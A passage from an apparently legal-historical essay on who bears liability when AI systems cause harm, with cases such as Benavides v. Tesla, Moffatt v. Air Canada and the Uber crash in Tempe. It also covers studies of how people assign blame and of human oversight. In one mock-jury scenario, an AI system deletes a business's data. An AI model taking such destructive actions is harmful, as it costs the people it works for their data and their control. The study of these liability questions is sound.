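If the cook is insolvent, several liability costs the diner $50,000, compared with the $20,000 she loses through her own carelessness. An AI company that wants to pay less may therefore gain more by blaming the user than by blaming the victim, especially in states that have abandoned the contributory negligence bar.

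### A driver, a carmaker and a $243 million verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) involved this kind of split. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV at about 60 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

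Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed, and Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and exaggerated what it could do. McGee admitted he had made a mistake but testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

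In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, Tesla owed only its 33 percent share, or about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

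Assigning most of the fault to McGee saved Tesla about $86.4 million in compensatory damages. The victims had already settled with him for an undisclosed amount, but few drivers could pay anything close to $86.4 million. In this respect, modern Florida law is harsher on innocent bystanders than nineteenth-century law, which generally let a victim collect the full amount from any of the wrongdoers who had caused a single injury. However, the privity rule would usually have prevented a nineteenth-century bystander from suing the manufacturer.

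The same split could weaken a company's reason to fit a safeguard. The guard in the earlier factory example cost $400 a year and prevented $1,000 a year in expected injuries. A firm that expects juries to assign it 33 percent of the fault would save only $330 a year in damages by fitting the guard, so it would leave the machine unguarded. Punitive damages reversed that effect in *Benavides* because Tesla owed more than the victims' entire loss. But juries award punitive damages in only a small share of injury cases, and other users may not be as sympathetic to the plaintiffs' case as McGee was.

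Blaming the driver can also defeat a claim completely. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed Micah Lee, a Model 3 owner. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on at the time. The jury found no manufacturing defect, so it never had to divide the fault.

### How mock jurors reassign the software's fault

In *Benavides* the jury could divide fault only between the driver and Tesla. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, about 36 percent of the 199 mock jurors also blamed the AI system itself. Each juror judged two of four stories, which involved a kidnapping that scammers faked with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

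In the first phase, jurors could still assign fault to the AI, and they did so much more often when the scenario included the deployer in the chain of causes. They assigned the AI some fault in nearly 40 percent of the responses about the manuscript, but in fewer than 10 percent of those about the weight-loss plan.

In the second phase, jurors had to divide the fault again with the AI excluded. The researchers used two measures to decide whether blame had "leaked" from the AI to the victim or the user. Three jurors who gave the same first answers about the manuscript show how the measures differ.

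| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Another participant, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| A third participant, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

The broader measure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI's 15 percent, as an employer answers for an employee. Only the participant who raised the deployer's share to 55 percent gave the deployer all of it. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent.

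The stricter measure allows everyone's share to grow in proportion. It does not count the answer of 12, 47 and 41 percent as leakage, because that participant had only scaled up the original shares to fill the gap. It does count the participant who more than doubled the victim's share while cutting the deployer's. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 responses (27 percent). The researchers had to leave out two responses that had originally put all the fault on the AI.

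The 27 percent figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame toward people, because the 73 percent figure partly reflects the assumption that the deployer should answer for everything the AI does. Some jurors may reasonably reject that assumption. Also, about a quarter of the responses that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which the researchers intended the deployer to have no fault. Jurors may have been right to move blame to the user in those stories.

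The victim's share matters most for contributory negligence. It rose by more than the researchers' margin for small changes in 40 of 97 responses under the broader measure and in 13 of 95 under the stricter one.

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether jurors would change their findings if they knew how the law would translate them into payments. They taught one group ordinary comparative fault with several liability. Each of the other groups learned a rule with a sharp cutoff, such as contributory negligence, a 50 percent bar, or joint and several liability. An on-screen calculator showed how each division of fault would affect the payments.

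Few participants took advantage of it. When participants learned a rule with a cutoff, only 10 of their 258 responses crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group without one. Nine of the ten moved in the victim's favor. None of the four rules had a clear effect alone, although together they raised the share of responses on the victim's side of the cutoff by about 4 percentage points. Participants who crossed the cutoff and explained their answers usually gave new reasons about the facts and did not mention the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to avoid the bar, while repeating almost the same explanation.

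This suggests that juries will not reliably spare victims from the old bar, but the test of contributory negligence was weak. Of the 58 responses from people who learned that rule, only 14 had initially put the victim's fault between 1 and 20 percent, where a small change could have restored the award. Real juries may also behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who studied real verdicts and found that juries in states with a 51 percent bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states without one. Other differences between the states could explain the result.

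The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. A real court would not ask jurors to assign fault to an AI system and then take it back. The study did not test what happens when jurors cannot assign fault to a careless human employee, so it cannot show whether people treat software differently.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. If blame moved from the AI to a user who couldn't pay, the victim could still collect from a deployer that was also at fault. This would not help when the jury shifts the AI's share of the blame to the victim. Under the broader measure, that happened in 23 of the 97 responses, with no increase in the user's share. The proposal could also make a small company that was 1 percent at fault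 pay for nearly all of someone else's carelessness.

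## Does nominal human oversight work like the fellow-servant rule?

Under both the fellow-servant rule and nominal human oversight, blame for a system's failure falls on the person nearest the accident, who usually has little control over the system and little money. A railroad could blame an injury on a switchman, and a hospital can blame a missed tumor on the doctor who approved the AI system's reading. But the legal effects are nearly opposite, because the switchman's carelessness defeated Farwell's claim against the railroad, while an employed doctor's carelessness usually makes the hospital liable to the patient.

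The victims are also different. Even in 1842, Shaw accepted that a railroad must pay a stranger whom its employee carelessly injured, and the patients, customers and pedestrians whom AI systems harm are strangers in this sense. A worker injured because a colleague failed to catch an AI error can usually claim workers' compensation. If nominal oversight keeps costs off companies, it must do so other than by barring these claims.

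### Whom does the overseer shield?

The answer depends on who employs the overseer and whether the overseer was careless.

| The overseer | Who pays for the overseer's mistake | Whom the overseer may shield |
|---|---|---|
| A careless employee of the deployer | The deployer | The developer, at least in part |
| A careful employee who had no real chance to catch the error | Nobody, unless the deployer or developer was itself at fault | The deployer and the developer |
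| A careless independent contractor | Usually the contractor or the contractor's insurer | The deployer and the developer |
| A careless customer, such as the driver of a partly automated car | The customer | The company that made the system |

Suppose a hospital's doctor carelessly approves a scan on which the AI system missed a tumor, and the patient's damages are $1 million. A jury puts 80 percent of the fault on the doctor and 20 percent on the developer. Under several liability, the hospital pays $800,000 and the developer $200,000. The patient is fully compensated, but the developer pays only a fifth of the cost of an error it may have been best able to prevent. Terms that require professionals to check the output help a developer argue for such a split, and the proposed RISE Act in the United States would protect some developers further.

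Now suppose the hospital allowed thirty seconds per scan, and no reasonable doctor would have noticed the tumor in that time. The doctor has done nothing wrong, so the hospital is not vicariously liable for the doctor's conduct, and on the UK panel's view it cannot be vicariously liable for the software either. The patient would have to prove that the hospital or the developer was itself careless, and the hospital could cite the doctor's review as evidence that it took care. Nominal oversight comes closest to protecting a deployer in this situation. The patient's best reply is that the hospital knew thirty seconds was too short. Nineteenth-century workers could make a similar argument when an employer had carelessly provided bad equipment or an incompetent co-worker.

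Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. A hospital is usually not vicariously liable for their negligence unless it led patients to believe the doctors were its employees. A driver who buys a car with driver-assistance software does not work for the manufacturer either, which is why Tesla did not have to pay the driver's share of the damages in *Benavides*.

An employer that pays for an employee's mistake may be able to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), a driver backed a truck into his father, who worked for the same company. Parliament had abolished the fellow-servant rule by then, so the company was liable to the father. But the House of Lords let the company's insurer recover the damages from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted willfully. Overseers today therefore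 rarely have to pay a victim's damages, but they can lose a job or a professional license, and a few face prosecution.

### An airline blames its chatbot

A company can also try to shift responsibility to the software itself, as the railroad did to the switchman. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of receiving their ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page on the site where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

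In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," and rejected the argument. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

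The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, though a California statute, AB 316, now rules out a similar defense. No human overseer was involved in the case, and Moffatt won by proving that the airline itself had been negligent. Negligence was fairly easy to prove for a wrong statement about the airline's own fares, but it would be much harder to prove for a missed tumor.

### The moral crumple zone

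Blaming an overseer can protect a company's reputation even when it does not change who pays the victim. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish studies how the press, the public and official reports assign blame. She leaves legal liability aside, though she expects this blame to influence it.

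Her aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot shut off and left two junior pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. To recover, they needed to push the nose down. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

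French investigators described a combination of frozen sensors, confusing feedback, poor training and crew mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. She also cites a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

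Still, Air France could not have avoided compensating the passengers' families by blaming the pilots. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims over international flights, makes an airline liable for its pilots' negligence.

Elish found a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but they were relying on misleading instruments. The pattern did not appear after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had almost no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame.

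### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

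| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other," ignoring her earlier movements after each change |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
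| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Uber had not designed the system to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk, and the system never correctly predicted Herzberg's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

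The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it put more test cars on the road.

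Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

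The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and failure to guard against their complacency. The agency also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

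Uber had good reason to expect inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had already completed the same route 73 times.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked a neighboring county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons, and sent the case back. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating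 Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Uber paid Herzberg's family despite the operator's presence, though nobody outside the settlement can tell whether that presence reduced the amount. Only the operator, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime, which fits Elish's idea better than the fellow-servant rule. Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road would probably have prevented the death, but Uber could have prevented it too. By December 2018, the company had restored the second operator, installed cameras that sent an alert when an operator looked away, and made Volvo's braking work alongside its own software. In Uber's simulation of the crash,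 its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Vasquez's inattention was typical of people who monitor reliable machines. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, industrial monitoring and aviation that found automation complacency, a decline in attention when a machine seldom fails. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its overseer less reliable.

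Many governments rely on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how officials should supervise them. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require officials to keep their discretion or to play a "meaningful" part. Green found that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

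Recent medical studies support his doubts. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors who were trained in AI diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice on all six cases, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 85 percent on average and the second 73 percent, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, and the doctors might have been more careful with real patients.

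Relying on a system can also weaken the skills needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers began using AI to help find polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these patients before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

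### Who gets the blame after a handoff?

Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* tested whom people blame when harm follows a handoff, the moment when a machine passes control or a decision to a person. Thirty jury-eligible Americans read sixteen accounts of accidents in which a car's AI system had told the driver to take over. They rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault. The average rating was 12.5. It barely changed when Avery asked a second group about the AI's developers instead of the AI, and it rose only to 15.4 when he asked a third group about the company that built the AI.

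The driver took most of the blame in all sixteen accounts, even when the accident happened almost immediately after the handoff. But in some accounts the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so the blame was not always unfair.

Avery's bail study is a better test because it compared a machine with a person in the same role. He told 130 people about a judge who followed an expert's recommendation and set bail at $40,000, though $5,000 was arguably more usual. The defendant spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Participants rated fault on a scale where 0 put all of it on the judge. The average rating was 37.6 when the expert was an AI system and 46.8 when the expert was human, which was statistically indistinguishable from equal fault. Participants thought the AI had far less moral capacity than the judge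 or the human expert, and Avery suggests that people hesitate to fault something they think incapable of wrongdoing.

In a further study of 80 people, some first read about research showing that handoffs put the person taking over at a disadvantage. Their average rating was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. A judge or expert witness could give jurors similar information, but Avery's text came close to telling participants what to answer by saying plainly that handoffs set people up to fail. In court, the other side would dispute that claim.

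A professional who overrules a system can also face more blame if the system was right. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, and 73 percent did when the AI had caught it. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 percent. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are wrong. Some patients would then have unnecessary tests, and the hospital would lose her independent judgment.

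### How much can one person check?

Even a fully attentive overseer has limited time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to convert Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. One engineer supervised the work for 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, or roughly 48,600 for each day of supervision. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the agents.

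To keep up with the output, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. A common guideline for careful reading, based on a study of code reviews at the technology company Cisco, is no more than 500 lines an hour. At that rate, one day's output would take 97 hours to read, and all of it would take 1,070 hours, or about 134 eight-hour days.

Sumner relied on other checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, every change went through two adversarial reviews, which look for faults, before the agents added it to the project. The agents then fixed about 1,600 errors found by the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.

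Tests have some advantages over reading code. A test runs the program on a particular input and checks the result. A computer can run thousands of tests after every change, and in a conversion the old version supplies the right answers. Someone comparing two lines of code may not notice that they treat an empty file differently, but a test with an empty file would reveal it. Tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, though, and they may miss a security weakness that both versions share. One engineer cannot read everything but can reasonably decide what to test and whether the results are good enough. The conversion appears to have gone smoothly. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Sumner as reporting that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed."

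Few overseers have an older version to compare with. A radiologist may not learn for months whether the AI read a scan correctly, so she has to look at the scan herself, which takes time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and denied that the software was AI, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to read a patient's file, whatever the software was.

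### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight effective for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical diagnosis. It places the duties on companies, not on the overseers. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a watch list, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

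Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, although a regulator could treat an impossible workload as a lack of support. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The victim does not receive the fine and would still have to sue under other laws, but might use the violation as evidence of negligence.

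EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date has moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

### What makes oversight more than nominal?

People can work well with AI when the arrangement suits them. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with an AI that marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk. With the AI, one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. Radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it did not measure how much the radiologists added. But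 they saw every scan, had more time for the difficult ones, and made the final decision.

A human overseer can also help a victim in court. If the hospital took the doctor out of the process, the patient could no longer hold it liable for an employee's negligence. The patient would have to prove that the hospital itself or the developer had been careless, which usually requires expensive technical evidence.

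An overseer needs enough time to check the system, information that reveals its mistakes, and the authority to overrule it. Shaw's argument that workers could protect themselves by watching one another depended on similar powers, but Farwell lacked the information because he could not see what the switchman was doing. Vasquez was better placed in some respects because she could see the road and brake whenever she chose. But the system did not show her that its classification of what was ahead kept changing, and its only alert came a fifth of a second before impact. Where nobody could realistically take over in time, the law can remove the duty to do so, as Britain plans to do for people in the driver's seat of an approved self-driving car.

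An employee's formal authority to overrule the system also has to be safe to use. If she must explain every disagreement to a manager and still meet a quota, she will probably overrule the system less often than she should.

Companies can measure whether their oversight works by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch. Airports already do this with luggage scanners, which sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to see whether the screener notices. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 medical scans, and the doctors overseeing it catch 20 percent of the planted errors. If they do equally well with real errors, about 80 will reach patients. Planted errors also keep overseers alert by making mistakes seem less rare. A hospital that had seen this test result would struggle to convince a court that it thought its doctors were catching the system's mistakes.

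## Did workplace injury reforms make employers prevent more accidents?

The reforms probably led employers to prevent more accidents on railroads and in factories, but the death rate in coal mines rose. Between the 1850s and 1920, legislatures first cut back the three defenses and then replaced most lawsuits over work injuries with fixed payments. Both changes made injuries more expensive for employers, but their effect on safety seems to have depended on how cheaply employers could prevent accidents.

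### Cutting back the defenses

Railroad workers were the first to benefit from reform. In 1862 Iowa made railroads liable when one employee's negligence injured another, and Wisconsin and Kansas followed in 1874. Ranney connects these laws to wider anger at railroads, many of which had charged discriminatory rates or gone bankrupt after towns invested in them. The railroads could still plead assumption of risk or contributory negligence.

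Britain's Employers' Liability Act of 1880 let workers in many industries besides railroads sue over defective equipment and careless supervisors. Alabama copied it almost word for word in 1885, and Massachusetts, Colorado and Indiana soon passed similar laws. The Massachusetts law limited damages to $4,000 and gave workers only 30 days to report an accident. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) counts 7 states that restricted at least one of the employer defenses outside the railroads in 1900, and 23 by 1911. Courts upheld most of the new laws but generally still let employers plead contributory negligence.

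Congress also regulated railroad equipment. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required interstate railroads to fit power brakes and couplers that locked automatically, so that brakemen no longer had to stand between moving cars to join them. Railroads had until 1900 to comply, and coupling accidents fell sharply as they complied. The act also stopped a railroad from pleading assumption of risk against a worker hurt by a car without the required equipment, even if he had known the equipment was missing.

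Railroads could still use contributory negligence to much the same effect. A Pennsylvania brakeman named Schlemmer was coupling a car that had no automatic coupler when he raised his head too high, and the cars crushed it. The state's courts ruled for the railroad because he had been careless. In *Schlemmer v. Buffalo, Rochester & Pittsburgh Railway* (1907), the US Supreme Court told them to reconsider, warning that assumption of risk could return "under another name." But when the case came back in 1911, the Court let the railroad win on contributory negligence.

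By then Congress had closed this gap for later accidents. Its first Federal Employers' Liability Act, in 1906, let a railroad worker recover reduced damages if his negligence was slight and the railroad's was gross by comparison. The Supreme Court struck the act down in January 1908 because it was not limited to interstate commerce. A few months later Congress passed a narrower act that ended the fellow-servant rule for interstate railroad workers and adopted comparative fault, so that even a worker who was mostly to blame could recover something. If the railroad's violation of a federal safety law had contributed to the injury, the worker's carelessness did not reduce his damages. Assumption of risk remained a defense in cases without such a violation until 1939. Railroad workers still have to prove negligence, but they no longer face the three defenses.

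### Payment without proof of fault

Workers' compensation made fault irrelevant in most cases. Germany introduced it in 1884. Britain followed in 1897 for railroads and other dangerous industries, and extended it to nearly all workers in 1906. Herbert Asquith, a future prime minister, compared an injured worker to a wounded soldier, whose pension should not depend on whether "the captain of the company is solvent or insolvent."

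British workers could still sue instead of claiming compensation, but the fellow-servant rule applied to those lawsuits. Judges gradually narrowed the rule. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v. English* (1937), the House of Lords held that a mine owner could not escape the duty to provide a safe system of work by delegating it to a qualified manager. Parliament abolished the rule in 1948, the year a national insurance scheme replaced compensation from employers. An injured worker could then claim the state benefit and also sue the employer over a co-worker's negligence, although courts subtracted part of the benefit from the damages.

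In 1910, New York passed a law requiring employers to compensate workers injured in dangerous jobs. A switchman claimed under it, and the state's highest court struck it down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911). Judge Werner accepted that the legislature could abolish the fellow-servant rule and the other defenses, but he held that making an employer pay when it had done nothing wrong amounted to "taking the property of A. and giving it to B."

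The day after the *Ives* decision, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in Manhattan killed 146 garment workers, whose employers had illegally locked the fire escape doors. The fire added to the anger over the ruling. In 1913 New York's voters amended the state constitution to permit workers' compensation, and the legislature passed a new compulsory law. Voters also rejected Werner's bid to become chief judge.

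Other courts were more receptive to compulsory laws. Washington's supreme court upheld one in September 1911, noting that states had already made railroads liable without fault when they failed to fence their tracks. Most states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose whether to join. Employers who stayed out lost all three defenses in any later lawsuit, which gave them a strong reason to join.

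*New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917) largely settled whether workers' compensation laws were constitutional. Jacob White, a night watchman for the railroad, had died on the job, and his widow claimed compensation under New York's new law. The US Supreme Court upheld her award, reasoning that a legislature could change or abolish the old defenses and that each side had received something for what it gave up. Employers had to pay even when they were not at fault but no longer risked large verdicts, while workers gave up full damages for smaller but more certain payments. The Court suggested that a state could not abolish the old rights without "providing a reasonably just substitute."

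By 1921, 42 of the 48 states had workers' compensation laws, and the last, Mississippi, adopted one in 1948. Most early laws excluded farm workers and domestic servants, who made up more than 40 percent of the workforce in 1910, according to Ranney.

### Why many employers wanted it

An employer facing lawsuits could not know whether a death would cost him nothing or several years of the worker's pay, and the odds were turning against him. State supreme courts decided 154 cases about non-railroad work accidents in 1900 and 490 in 1911, by Fishback and Kantor's count. Over the same period, spending on employers' liability and accident insurance more than tripled after inflation. Each new liability act also raised the possibility that the next would go further.

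As pressure grew to end their defenses, eleven Minnesota employers formed an association in December 1908 to promote workers' compensation, according to Kantor and Fishback in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*. They expected compensation to pay injured workers quickly, avoid expensive lawsuits and keep costs stable. George Gillette, the association's president, soon agreed with William McEwen of the state labor federation that they would pursue compensation together and that the unions would stop trying to amend the liability laws.

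They then disagreed about how much employers should pay. Gillette wanted workers to pay 20 percent of the insurance cost and an employer's liability for any one accident to be capped at $50,000. McEwen thought labor should accept a modest law and improve it later, but his federation refused to support his bill without higher benefits. The legislature passed a law in 1913. Its benefits ranked nineteenth among the 22 states that had passed such laws by then, but by 1921 they ranked tenth of 42, largely because organized labor had gained political power.

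Employers could not easily have made the same bargain privately. The cases on contracting out showed that most American courts would not enforce a worker's promise, made before any injury, not to sue for negligence. A company that offered benefits to every injured worker would therefore have paid people with no legal claim, while those with strong claims could still sue. Workers' compensation laws imposed the exchange that courts had refused to enforce, but with benefits set by legislatures. Insurers also gained, because employers now had to cover their whole workforce. Premiums for the new insurance reached $114 million by 1920, while Fishback and Kantor estimate that premiums for the old liability insurance fell by only $41.5 million.

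Some employers also expected their workers to pay for the benefits. In 1911 an employer in Washington State predicted that a proposed two-cent contribution to a first-aid fund would come out of "the laboring man by necessary reduction of wage scale."

### What workers gained and gave up

New Jersey's 1911 law, a model for many other states, paid a widow with two children 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) calculated that the family of a man who earned the national average of $14.83 a week would have received $6.67 a week for nearly six years, or about $2,000 in all. With a $100 funeral payment, the benefits had a present value of about $1,840, the sum that would cover them if invested at 5 percent interest. This equaled two and a half years of the man's income. Under the old system,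 families had received about half a year's income on average, counting those who got nothing.

After the reforms, far fewer bereaved families went without compensation. In 1915, 2.9 percent of those surveyed in Ohio received nothing, as did 9.4 percent in Connecticut. Employers' records show that they were also paying more. Wisconsin employers spent about 25 cents on injured workers' wages and medical care for every $100 of payroll in 1906, and workers there received 82 cents in 1913. At the Stonega mines in Virginia, which had one of the least generous laws, payments rose from 97 cents to $1.70.

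Adam Rogalas's widow, who lost her lawsuit in Pittsburgh, would have done much better under New Jersey's law. She would have been entitled to at least $5 a week for 300 weeks without having to prove that the company was at fault. That comes to at least $1,500, compared with the $400 the company's agent had offered her.

But a family with a strong claim gave up the chance of much more. Ten years of lost earnings would have been a low estimate of full court damages for a death, and New Jersey's law provided a quarter of that. Families of well-paid workers lost more because the state capped payments at $10 a week, which was a third of the wage of a man who had earned $30. Across the country, injured workers received at most about two-thirds of their lost wages and nothing for pain, and they waited between three days and two weeks for payments to begin. A few states, including Arizona, let workers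 decide after an injury whether to sue or take compensation, but most workers whose employers had joined the system lost the right to sue them for negligence.

Many workers also paid for the benefits through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared pay across states and years as the laws took effect, adjusting for business conditions and workers' skills. They measured benefits by the amount a worker could expect to receive, averaged over everyone, including the many who would never be hurt. When that amount rose by one cent an hour, hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents in coal mining and one cent in lumber, but did not fall measurably in the unionized building trades.

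Insurance cost employers about 1.67 cents for each cent of expected benefits, so the coal estimate implies that mine owners passed the entire cost on to miners. Nonunion miners appear to have lost the most. In one version of the analysis, their pay fell by 2.7 cents for each cent of benefits, compared with 0.4 cents for miners in a fully unionized state. Another version showed no such difference over the full period, but both showed smaller losses for union miners before 1916.

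Even at that price, the new coverage was probably worth having. Private insurers could not easily tell careful workers from careless ones, so they charged a lot and limited what they sold. Aetna limited some coal miners to as little as $250 of accidental death cover, while a physician could buy $10,000. Families therefore had to protect themselves by saving. Fishback and Kantor studied a federal survey of 7,475 working-class households, taken between 1917 and 1919. They estimated that a worker who moved from Virginia, which did not yet have workers' compensation, to Maryland, which did, could save $13 to $18 less a year, or about a fifth of what the average household saved.

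### How insurance affected the decision to buy a guard

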